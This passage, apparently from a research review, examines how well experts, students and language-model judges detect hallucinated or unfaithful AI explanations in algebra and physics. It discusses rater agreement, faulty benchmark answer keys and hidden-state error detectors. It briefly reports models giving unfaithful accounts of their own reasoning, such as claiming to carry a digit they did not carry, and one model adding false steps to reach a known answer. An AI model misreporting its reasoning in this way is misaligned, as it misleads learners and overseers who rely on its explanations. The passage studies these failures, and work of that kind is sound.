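An explanation can be plausible and faithful and still rely on the wrong things. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) propose a further criterion, expert alignment, which an explanation meets if it uses the considerations a specialist would use. A model might correctly predict that a patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but base this on the patient's demeanour, whereas a doctor would look at age and temperature.

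Specialists first agree on a list of criteria for each task. GPT-5-mini then splits an explanation into individual claims, discards the irrelevant or unsupported ones, and groups the rest by criterion. Each group scores 1 if it fully matches its criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches and 0 otherwise. A claim takes the highest score among its groups, and a discarded claim gets 0. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, including the discarded ones.

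The seven tasks come from cosmology, psychology and medicine. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2-Pro's alignment score averaged 0.90 when it inferred properties of the universe from maps of matter, but 0.43 when it predicted sepsis. Across models, alignment mostly had no significant correlation with accuracy. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that strong models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. The score can't establish that, since it covers only the considerations a model mentions. A mathematics teacher would presumably have accepted Claude's account of carrying, even though Claude didn't reach its answer that way.

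Alignment also doesn't guarantee correctness. In the paper's own example, "the patient is not at risk as they are 37" gets full marks for considering age, although young people can develop sepsis too. In algebra, a criterion might require an explanation of "add 6" to mention opposite operations. The invented rule that both sides must grow would correctly score 0, but GPT-3's explanation that ended in 10 + 6 = -4y + 6 would earn credit for its reason despite the wrong equation. Because of averaging, an explanation with one good claim can also score 1 even if it omits everything else a pupil needs.

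### What a reader can detect

A teacher or physicist can check the mathematics in an explanation and judge whether it uses the right considerations. These are properties of the text and the problem, as is an unsupported jump to a correct answer.

A reader can also catch some unfaithful explanations. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model working on a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter. The stated calculation can't have produced the 13, and the text doesn't show what did.

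Other cases can be detected only by asking the model more than one question. Gemini's correct reply about the river looks faultless until the reader sees its reply to the reversed question. Similarly, a reader can tell that a planted hint caused an answer only by comparing the same model's answers with and without the hint. A teacher can run either test in a chatbot, but not from a pupil's printout alone.

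No reader, however careful or expert in mathematics, can detect the false self-report about 36 + 59 from the text, because the text would be identical if Claude had carried the 1. A wrong answer can also mislead. A teacher who sees 85 will diagnose a forgotten carry, although the model's estimate may have been too low. Arcuschin and colleagues accordingly consider written reasoning more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one. An expert can check the mathematics, but that doesn't verify whether the model did what a sentence such as "I carried the 1" describes.

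## How experts judge an explanation and how far they agree

A mathematics teacher can see that "both sides must grow" is no reason to add 6, and other teachers would agree. Measuring how often a model gives such faulty reasons is harder, because researchers must first decide what counts as one explanation, how serious a fault must be to count, and what raters may see before they answer. These decisions can greatly change the measured percentage even if the model's text stays the same.

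### From a verdict to a rate

GPT-3's explanation of the step "add 6" in solving 10 = -6 - 4y gave a good reason but ended with a wrong equation. A rater who marks each sentence separately will report both true and false statements, while one who marks the explanation as a whole will report a single hallucinated explanation.

The unit matters even more in long texts. Suppose a chatbot gives ten replies in each tutoring session, and each reply independently has a 5.5% chance of containing an error. About 57% of sessions will be free of errors (0.945 to the tenth power), so 43% will contain at least one. A pupil about to start a session should care about the per-session rate. But that rate rises when a chatbot gives more replies, so the per-reply rate is fairer for comparing two chatbots.

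Raters can answer yes or no, or they can give a score. Olympiad graders award up to seven points, and the teachers in the algebra experiment by Shahriar and colleagues rated five statements about each explanation. Scores carry more information, but an average of 3 out of 4 can mean that every explanation was slightly unclear, or that two thirds were excellent and the rest worthless. Researchers must choose a cut-off to turn scores into a rate, and their choices differ between studies. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier evaluations of AI tutors for relying on subjective protocols and propose a common taxonomy.

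Raters who know that a batch of explanations came from an improved prompt may judge it more kindly, so a comparison of prompts needs raters who can't tell which prompt produced which explanation. They should also work without seeing each other's verdicts. A reference solution helps them catch slips, but it tempts them to compare the explanation with it line by line instead of checking the reasoning. If the reference solution contains a mistake, they may also mark a correct explanation as wrong.

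### Agreement beyond chance

If two raters hand out verdicts at random, they will still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that agreement:

κ = (pₒ - pₑ) / (1 - pₑ)

Here pₒ is the fraction of explanations on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. If one rater labels a fraction a of the explanations as hallucinated, and the other labels a fraction b, then pₑ = ab + (1 - a)(1 - b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

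For example, two teachers read the same 100 explanations and disagree about 10. If each calls half the explanations hallucinated, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.90 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.80. If each calls only 10 hallucinated, chance agreement is 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), and kappa drops to 0.44, although they still agree on 90 explanations.

The drop reflects a real problem. In the second case, both teachers report a hallucination rate of 10%, but only five explanations appear on both of their lists of ten. As models improve and hallucinations become rarer, a high percentage of agreement therefore becomes weaker evidence that experts can identify them.

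McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that kappa's correction for chance rests on the doubtful assumption that raters guess on every item, when trained raters seldom guess. McHugh therefore recommends reporting both kappa and plain percentage agreement. On a widely used scale, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher ones as "almost perfect". McHugh is stricter and places little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. Raters also agree more easily on sharply different outcomes, such as whether a patient survived, than on fine distinctions, such as how red a wound is. Experts would therefore probably agree more easily on whether an explanation contains a false equation than on whether it is clear.

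Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. Two physicists who learned the same oversimplified rule can both reject a correct explanation, and their shared mistake counts as agreement when kappa is calculated. Cohen noted that usually "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

### Errors in college algebra tutoring

*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) examined whole tutoring dialogues. Evaluators played the student on 30 college algebra problems from an existing tutoring program, using each of five ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. The opening prompt asked the model to nudge the student in the right direction without giving the answer. Two reviewers then read the 150 dialogues independently. All five models are obsolete and their error rates are out of date, but the way the study measured those rates is still instructive.

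The final answer was right in 88.6% of the dialogues, and the reviewers rated 90% as high-quality tutoring, but only 56.6% were free of errors. This last figure is the strict rate per session, since a single false statement made a dialogue incorrect. It corresponds to the 57% in the invented chatbot example above.

The threshold for "high quality" was lenient. Reviewers scored clarity, feedback, support, problem-solving strategies and encouragement from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and any total above 10 counted as high quality. A dialogue rated "fair" on four criteria and "good" on the fifth would qualify with 11. None of the five criteria directly measures whether the mathematics is correct, although a reviewer might mark down clarity for an illogical explanation. By subtraction, at least 48 of the dialogues that one reviewer rated high quality contained an error, as did at least 52 of the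 other's. A rater who judges only how well a model teaches will therefore miss many hallucinated explanations.

Gupta and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.82 for whether a dialogue was fully correct, but that value is impossible given their own counts. If one reviewer passes 22 of 30 dialogues and the other passes 15, they must disagree on at least seven. The table shows this minimum disagreement for each model, along with the highest kappa possible given the counts.

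| Model | Right final answer | Error-free, reviewer 1 | Error-free, reviewer 2 | Fewest possible disagreements | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 13 | 15 | 2 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 21 | 24 | 3 | 0.74 |
| o1-mini | 26 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 0.74 |
| o1-preview | 27 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 0.53 |
| All 150 dialogues | 133 | 87 | 83 | 18 | 0.76 |

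The reported kappa of 0.82 is too high for the counts. With at least 18 disagreements, the reviewers agreed on at most 132 of 150 dialogues, or 88%. They passed 58% and 55.3% of the dialogues, so chance agreement is 0.58 × 0.553 + 0.42 × 0.447, or about 0.509. The highest possible kappa is therefore (0.88 - 0.509)/(1 - 0.509), or about 0.76. A kappa of 0.82 would require about 13 disagreements. The 0.82 can't be the average of the five models' kappas either, because that average is at most 0.75. Either the counts or the kappa must be wrong, unless they come from different rounds of rating. The other reported kappa, 0.85 for quality, fits the counts if the reviewers disagreed on only four dialogues.

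A true value of 0.76 would still be respectable. The reviewers' disagreement about individual models is a more serious problem. Reviewer 1 found more error-free dialogues from o1-preview than from any other model, while reviewer 2 found as many from o1-preview as from GPT-4, and fewer than from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gupta and colleagues remark that newer models often did worse than older ones, but for errors in the dialogues, that depends on the reviewer.

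The overall rate is more reliable, since each reviewer passed more than half of the dialogues, but it depends on how one combines their verdicts. At most 76 dialogues (51%) satisfied both reviewers, and at least 94 (63%) satisfied one or both. The reported 56.6% is the average of the two reviewers' rates.

It is also unclear what most of the errors were. About 48 dialogues must have had a right final answer and an error somewhere, but the published list of recurring problems includes only six cases of a right answer with faulty intermediate steps. It also includes four cases in which the model refused to accept a student's correct answer and three in which it rejected correct intermediate steps. Some rejections were about the form of the answer, such as 2 in place of √4. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a model that insists on one form has said something false.

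### When the answer key is wrong

The reviewers could trust the tutoring program's answers in algebra at this level, but in advanced physics the reference solution itself may be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a Yale-led audit of six widely used collections of physics questions. From four of the collections, the researchers gathered 250 questions on which the automatic judge had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 model that GPT-6 has since overtaken. Physics PhD students then decided what was at fault in each case. For the other two collections, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed the questions regardless of how the model had answered.

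| Collection | Apparent model errors | Model at fault | Automatic judge at fault | Question or reference solution at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

Only 19 of the 308 apparent model errors were real. The count of 308 may be slightly too high, because its 58 cases from CritPt and CMT-Benchmark include faulty questions that the model may have answered as the author intended. An automatic judge had rejected the other 250 answers, and the experts attributed 143 of those rejections to the question or reference solution, 95 to the judge and 12 (under 5%) to the model.

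Non-specialists can spot some of the faults. A question from HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, asks for the value of (1 - cos θ₁₄)/(1 - cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. A cosine is never more than 1, so this ratio can't be negative, but the reference answer was -√2. The model's answer, 2 - √2, was correct. The reference solution had the right algebra but a mistake in the last line. On a PHYBench question, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the automatic judge gave it no credit because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, although the two are equal.

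A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and lists three possible durations, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to determine the answer. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, so a sound abstention was marked as an error.

The UGPhysics question was whether a damped particle on a spring can return to its equilibrium position sooner with less friction than the "critical" amount. The reference answer was no, which matches the textbook rule that critical damping is fastest, but that rule is about settling without overshooting. With less friction, the particle can reach the equilibrium position earlier and shoot past it, so the model's answer of yes was correct. An expert who relied on the textbook rule could have made the same mistake as the reference answer's author.

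### How far the physicists agreed

Two reviewers marked 196 of the 250 rejected answers, and they chose the same label, out of three, for 140 of them (71%). If reviewers used each label about as often as it appears among the final labels, chance agreement would be about 47% and kappa about 0.46. That kappa is well below McHugh's threshold, even though the reviewers were physicists judging short final answers.

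In 34 of the 56 disagreements, both reviewers cleared the model and differed only over whether to blame the question or the automatic judge. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. That is more than the 12 real errors counted after a third reviewer settled every disagreement. Even if all 22 had gone against the model, at most 34 of the 250 rejections, or about 14%, would have been real errors. Most rejections were therefore undeserved however the disagreements were settled, although the exact figure of 12 is uncertain.

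The reviewers also weren't fully independent, because they saw a preliminary review written by an AI before deciding. Two people who read the same draft verdict are more likely to agree with it and with each other, so physicists working unaided might have agreed less than 71% of the time. The procedure for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark was better in that it asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, but each of those questions had only one reviewer, so agreement can't be measured.

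Reviewers checked only whether the final answer was right, so a correct guess counted as a success, and the audit doesn't show how many of the explanations were sound. Nobody audited the 252 answers that the automatic judges had accepted, so an error would have gone unnoticed if the model and the reference solution both made it.

The figure of 12 in 250 comes from questions the model had failed at every attempt, so it is not the model's error rate. On the 116 HLE-Physics questions that remained after the audit, 78.7% of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers were correct over four attempts per question, up from 47.3% on the original 202.

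### What the model still got wrong

Ansari and colleagues then looked at 45 valid or repaired questions that GPT-5.6-Sol mostly failed. They describe three patterns:

- **Answering a related question.** A problem in quantum field theory asked for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals (1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128) instead of the numbers themselves, which add up to 192.
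- **Overlooking allowed cases.** All four attempts at another problem accepted the claim that a material is superconducting. The question allowed a case in which electrons can't move between sites at all, and in that case the claim is false.
- **Applying valid results outside their scope.** A projectile explodes in flight, and the question concerns where the fragments land. The model reasoned from the motion of their centre of mass. The fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't show where the centre of mass was at any one moment.

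The symmetry factors are a misreading and the other two are invalid inferences, so none of the three is an invented fact. The projectile argument uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold, which is the fault that Yoshida and colleagues found most often in a 2024 model. It would also be the most persuasive of the three bad explanations, because physics students learn that an explosion doesn't change the path of the centre of mass. To object, a reader has to notice a condition missing from the explanation.

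### When the model corrects the experts

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid bad answer keys in *TheoPhysEval* by asking leading researchers for unpublished problems from their own specialities, with solutions they had worked out themselves. A typical one of the 50 problems would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The best system, GPT-6 Astra with internet access and calculation tools, got 49 of the final answers right.

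Astra initially scored below 49 because Chandra and colleagues marked several more of its answers wrong. They went back to the experts who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. The one remaining failure was a puzzle that asked for an equation producing a given curve. No other system solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the puzzle's solution relies somewhat on a play on the question's wording.

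This outcome is expected when a very accurate model is scored against a fairly accurate answer key. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of the reference answers are right and that the model's mistakes are independent of theirs. If the model is right 60% of the time, only the reference answer is wrong in about 7% of the cases where the two differ. If the model is right 98% of the time, that share rises to about 71%. The key is the same in both cases, but the more accurate model makes so few errors that the key's errors cause most of the disagreements. An error rate measured against an unchecked key therefore becomes less meaningful as models improve.

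The corrections in TheoPhysEval are credible because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so a corrected calculation that matches the model's value is strong evidence. But the experts made these corrections after a model had disagreed, so an error that Astra shared with a reference solution would not have prompted a check. Some experts had used AI tools while solving their problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Two prompts also left conventions open, and Chandra and colleagues extended the answer key to accept the systems' choices.

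As in the Yale audit, the marking covered only final answers, but the reasoning before them can also go wrong. One problem was set in four-dimensional spacetime, but two weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3, used published formulas that hold only in five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have spotted some of the weaker systems' errors at once. Claude Opus 5.5's errors were subtler. In one case, it took its starting values from a relevant paper, although the prompt specified different ones.

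### Whose judgement counts

Norman and colleagues define a hallucination by the judgement of a human expert capable of assessing the statement. Taken literally, this would make Astra's correct answers hallucinations when the researchers marked them wrong, but not after the experts found their own mistakes, even though the text had not changed. Whether a statement counts as a hallucination would then depend as much on the expert's own working as on the model's output.

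The working definition depends on what a competent expert *would* find, which can sensibly be read as what the expert would find after redoing the disputed step with enough time and the model's reasoning at hand. The expert's first verdict is then evidence of a hallucination, but it can be mistaken. A teacher's first verdict is enough for "both sides must grow", but for a research calculation by a model that gets 49 out of 50 right, the first verdict is a reason to check both the expert's work and the model's.

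A fluent but wrong argument can persuade a tired expert, so a definition of hallucination that lets the expert reconsider might reward models for being persuasive. The safeguard is to have the expert redo the calculation rather than just reread the explanation. An expert working for Ren and colleagues caught a model's false claim about a prime number this way. Having a second expert derive the result without seeing either answer would be safer still, but it could take another day of a specialist's time for every problem.

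Norman and colleagues argue instead that experts should help create a test from the beginning, because researchers outside the field don't know what to ask. That is probably necessary, but the physics audit shows that it isn't enough. Experts wrote the questions in HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, and reviewers found faults in 86 of 202, 30 of 50 and 21 of 56 of them, respectively. In the three collections drawn from existing exercises and exams, 13% to 26% of the questions were faulty. The comparison is rough, since the expert-written questions are harder and the reviewers didn't check all the collections in the same way. Still, the older exercises may have fewer faults because many classes of students have already found the mistakes, while few people have read a new research question.

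Many of these faults are omissions. A CritPt question about a magnetic model required an energy to three decimal places without specifying which of two common conventions it used for the particles' spin. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Specialists who always use the same convention may not notice the omission. A model that explains its answer under the other convention isn't hallucinating, even if its answer differs from the answer key.

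Some disagreements between raters can't be settled by a better calculation or a stronger model. In the algebra experiment, the teachers who accepted explanations of less efficient steps had a different view of what a pupil needs from an explanation. In such cases, a study has to state which convention it follows and report how many raters would have decided otherwise.

### What a computer-checked proof can settle

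In mathematics, a program can do part of the expert's work. Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", the problem that no mathematician can personally verify every result their work relies on. Writing proofs in Lean used to take specialists a long time, but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now use Lean to verify their own papers.

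If a derivation is written in Lean, a program can check it, which removes most of the problems in this section. Fatigue doesn't affect the program, it needs no reference solution, and two people who run it get the same verdict. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, three were withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of those three had a Lean proof.

But Lean checks only the statement in the code, so someone still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code accompanying an OpenAI paper did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI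 had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. The post recommends several tests to run before relying on AI-written code.

The gap between code and text is wider for explanations. A short Lean proof can establish that j - 6 = -9 gives j = -3, and a model could put it next to the claim that both sides must grow before j can stand alone. The proof would be valid even though the explanation is nonsense, because nothing in the code corresponds to that claim.

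Lean can test a general rule if somebody first translates it into a formal statement. For example, GPT-3's claim that "we cannot divide" 2x + 12 = -x by 2 can be translated as the claim that the division changes the solutions, which Lean can disprove. A teacher still has to judge whether a warning about inequalities belongs in an explanation of an equation, and whether a beginner will understand the reason given.

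In physics, much of the risk comes from turning a situation into equations. Formalising the magnetic model would have forced its author to choose a spin convention, which would have exposed the missing information. Lean could accept the centre-of-mass argument for the exploding projectile if the argument assumed that all the fragments land at the same moment, but a physicist would still have to notice that the question doesn't say so.

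## Whether students and automatic judges catch what experts catch

An expert may need a day to check a research calculation, and most students have no expert to ask. Students therefore usually check explanations themselves, and researchers who need thousands of explanations checked often use another language model.

### Experts and lay readers on the same texts

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025), nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated explanations of a computer program's predictions about loans and diabetes. Each question came with two replies, one assembled from fixed templates and one written by an OpenAI model. Raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it was accurate and grounded in the data they could see.

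| Raters | Template text | Model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The paper reports that experts found the model's text less accurate than the templates and laypeople found it more accurate, but only the experts' difference is statistically significant. The two groups gave the model's text almost the same score but disagreed about the templates, which were stiffly worded. The experts' main advantage was therefore that they could recognise an accurate text despite its awkward style.

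The experts rated one type of explanation much lower than the laypeople did, with averages of 2.35 and 3.29. These explanations described how much each factor had contributed to a prediction, and the model sometimes reversed the meaning of the bars in a chart. However, individual raters hardly agreed about accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa is about zero when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople. The averages show a tendency, but we can learn little from a single expert's rating in this study.

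### Students looking for errors

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four short solutions by GPT-5.1 to basic questions in mechanics and electromagnetism. Of the students, 94.7% and 89.5% rejected the two incorrect solutions, and 89.5% and 68.4% accepted the two correct ones. The acceptance rates matter because a student who rejected everything would catch every error. Overall, students wrongly rejected a correct solution in 21.1% of cases and wrongly accepted an incorrect one in 7.9%. Deutsch and Oca nonetheless conclude that students do not reliably detect hallucinated solutions.

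Students who used AI more often tended to be less accurate at judging the solutions (a rank correlation of -0.36). This evidence is weak because each student judged only four solutions, and it doesn't show that using AI caused the mistakes.

Finding the error in a solution is harder than rejecting its answer. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 students in a power engineering course looked for three errors that OpenAI's o1 had made in one problem. Eleven students found all three, seven found none, and the 30 students together found 50 of a possible 90. One student solved the problem before looking at the model's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know how to continue. Solving a problem independently is a good way to check a model, but it fails when the student and the model make the same mistake.

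Two 2023 studies show how much a student's knowledge matters for catching errors, though they used versions of ChatGPT that made far more errors than current models. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, 102 students compared flawed ChatGPT answers with a sample solution. They rated the sample solution most accurate on the two easier questions. On the hardest one, about fluid dynamics, which most had never seen, they rated one of the flawed answers just as highly. *Unreflected Acceptance* reports that physics students believed 91% of ChatGPT's correct answers and 57% of its incorrect ones. It also reports that they rated only 47% of all answers as correct, which is impossible if all three figures cover the same answers.

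Students can also reject an explanation because they can't follow it. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students asked ChatGPT or Gemini to solve a physics problem. Two researchers found all the solutions correct, but no student accepted one as valid after a first reading, and twelve had trouble following the mathematics. The students were sensible to withhold judgement, but a researcher who counted their verdicts would have recorded all 20 correct solutions as doubtful.

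### Why a contradiction is easier to notice than a false premise

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a reply lead people to believe it. In the main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no trivia questions. For each question they saw a reply from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

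| Reply | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, and they scored explanations of right and wrong answers nearly the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

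Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with Theta's wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

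Still, a novice can use a contradiction as a cue, because noticing it requires only the text. A reader who knows nothing about Brazil can see that 213 million is not two thirds of 430 million. Noticing a false premise requires comparing the text with something outside it. In an earlier, smaller study by the same researchers, people asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, a mistake that doesn't by itself create a contradiction. One participant accepted the answer and found the mistake only after checking sources.

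The same difference appears in algebra. GPT-3 wrote that 4v and -4v are both on the left side of 4v - 17 = -4v, and a pupil can see from the equation that this is false. The invented rule that both sides must grow before j can stand alone is much harder to catch. In j - 6 = -9, adding 6 raises the right side from -9 to -3, so the rule fits everything in the explanation. To see that the rule is false, the pupil would need another equation, such as j + 6 = 9, where the right side shrinks from 9 to 3, but a pupil who can solve that equation probably doesn't need the explanation.

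In their study of statistics feedback, Herklotz and colleagues found errors that differ in how easily students can notice them. On a question about owning dogs or cats, GPT-4 mentioned birds and fish, which a student can notice by rereading the question. Eight other pieces of feedback confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, with one whose categories have no order. A student who is still learning what "ordinal" means lacks the knowledge to spot this mistake. Herklotz and colleagues expect such errors to do more lasting harm.

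Some contradictions take expertise to see, such as the one in ChatGPT-4's reply about momentum. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues acknowledge that the cue may have little effect when it depends on specialist knowledge. The cue will probably also become less useful as models improve, because an argument like GPT-5.6-Sol's about the exploding projectile can be wrong even when no two of its lines conflict.

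### Asking a model to mark each step

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, used automatic judges to mark derivations for a collection of 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems. Each judge first divides a response into its key steps. It gives a step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but there is a slip or a missing condition, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. Each judge is instructed to grade the derivation the model wrote, since a valid solution may differ from the reference. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each mark every response, and the final score is the mean of their scores.

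To validate the method, human experts graded 800 responses, and a second expert graded 400 of them. The two experts' agreement was 0.95, which measures their consistency with each other rather than the judges' accuracy. Agreement between pairs of judges was 0.81 to 0.87. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' mean score differed from the human score by an average of 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics.

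A judge's total score can be close to an expert's even when the judge has missed the fault the expert found. Suppose an expert marks four steps 1, 1, 0, 1 and a judge marks them 1, 0, 1, 1. Both give the response 0.75, but the judge has accepted the incorrect third step and rejected the correct second one. The validation compares only scores for whole responses, so it can't detect this.

Xu and colleagues describe one case in which GPT-5.2 and an expert scored a step differently. The task included finding the change in entropy when two identical balls at different temperatures touch. The response used the standard formula and got the right result. The expert gave the step 1, but GPT-5.2 gave it 0.5 because the response didn't explain the reversible path that the formula depends on. The difference was about how much a solution has to explain, not whether the physics was right.

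### What a reference solution changes

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing the official solution improves a model's marking. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had given to school and textbook questions. The prompt told them to compare each answer with the solution, award a whole number of marks, add no criteria of their own, and credit a different method if it was clearly correct. The models returned only the mark. Three people also marked every answer, and their majority mark served as the standard.

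Without the solutions, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With the solutions, they did so for only two. One of the 13 questions asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool measuring 28.0 by 8.5 metres and 1.8 metres deep. GPT-3.5 answered 4,198,320 newtons, which is the weight of the water. The official answer, 28 million newtons, also includes the air pressing down on the water. GPT-3.5's arithmetic was correct, but it left out the air pressure, and the judges missed the omission as a novice would.

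With the solutions, however, cases in which all five models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks rose from 9 to 12. The models rejected the correct answer 9.361 yards, for example, where the textbook has 9.4. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a reference makes judges stricter about answers that are phrased or rounded differently.

The judges also received false solutions, with changes such as a reversed sign or a factor of ten. With these, the five models' combined mark was off by an average of 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% with no solution and 8% with the correct one. Human markers differed from the majority by about 5%. A false reference is much worse than none, which is a serious problem in research-level physics, where audits have found many faulty reference solutions.

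An automatic judge can also match human marks without recognising quality. On short physics essays, showing the judges sample essays with their marks cut the average error from 13.4 to 3.2 marks out of 100, but the correlation between their ranking and the human ranking stayed close to zero. The judges had learned which marks people usually give. The human markers barely agreed on the ranking either, so there was little expert judgement to reproduce. Ratings of how clear or helpful an explanation is could have the same weakness.

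### Finding the first wrong step

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave models incorrect step-by-step solutions and asked for the first wrong step. On 1,002 attempts at primary-school word problems, GPT-4o found it 54.5% of the time, and 63.6% of the time when it could see the reference solution. On more advanced problems, the reference solution raised its accuracy only from 39.3% to 43.7%. Picking a step at random would succeed about 18% of the time on the primary-school problems and about 10% on the more advanced ones.

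The reference solution helped so little partly because it often uses a different method from the student's. In one example, the student introduces an unknown x and needs six steps, while the reference solution is direct and takes three, so the steps don't correspond. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the student's solution with as few corrections as possible and then look for the error. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the advanced problems to 49.4%.

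Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving mathematics problems, was 45.0% accurate on the word problems with no reference but only 19.1% accurate with the rewritten solution. When rewriting, it often left the student's mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the known answer. Across all the models, the ability to solve a problem had little to do with the ability to find the error in someone else's attempt.

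These models date from 2024 or earlier, and it is uncertain how well current ones would do on the same test. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) contains some encouraging evidence from a trial in which o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, proofread exemplary solutions for a first-year course. The model correctly identified two that proved the wrong statement, one with a misleading substitution and one with a calculation mistake. Most of its false alarms came from missing context, such as which earlier results students could use, and stating these assumptions in the prompt prevented most of them. However, the trial didn't measure how often the model finds a student's first error. Newer models still miss faults that experts find, as the three 2026 models in the solution-hacking detector did.

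### Looking inside the model

Other detectors use the numbers inside the model instead of judging its text. As a model processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, start from the idea that hidden states change smoothly while the reasoning is sound and jump at the first error. Their method has four stages:

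1. Average the hidden states of all the tokens in each step, which gives one list of numbers per step.
2. Using solutions with labelled errors, find the directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps, and score each step by its position and by how abruptly it moves.
3. Train a small network on these scores and the error labels, so that it can assess new steps from the hidden states alone.
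4. In a new solution, flag the first step whose score passes a threshold.

On one collection of mathematics solutions, the network found the first error 92.9% of the time. On another, ProcessBench, it found the first error only 34.4% of the time, while a method based only on the model's uncertainty about each next token reached 46.3%. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the network beats simpler methods on both collections. When Alvarez and Baheri trained the network on one language model and used it on another, accuracy fell from about 75% to between 27% and 35%. The network had apparently learned peculiarities of one model and one kind of text. Alvarez and Baheri also point out that no method of this kind can find an error that leaves the hidden states looking normal.

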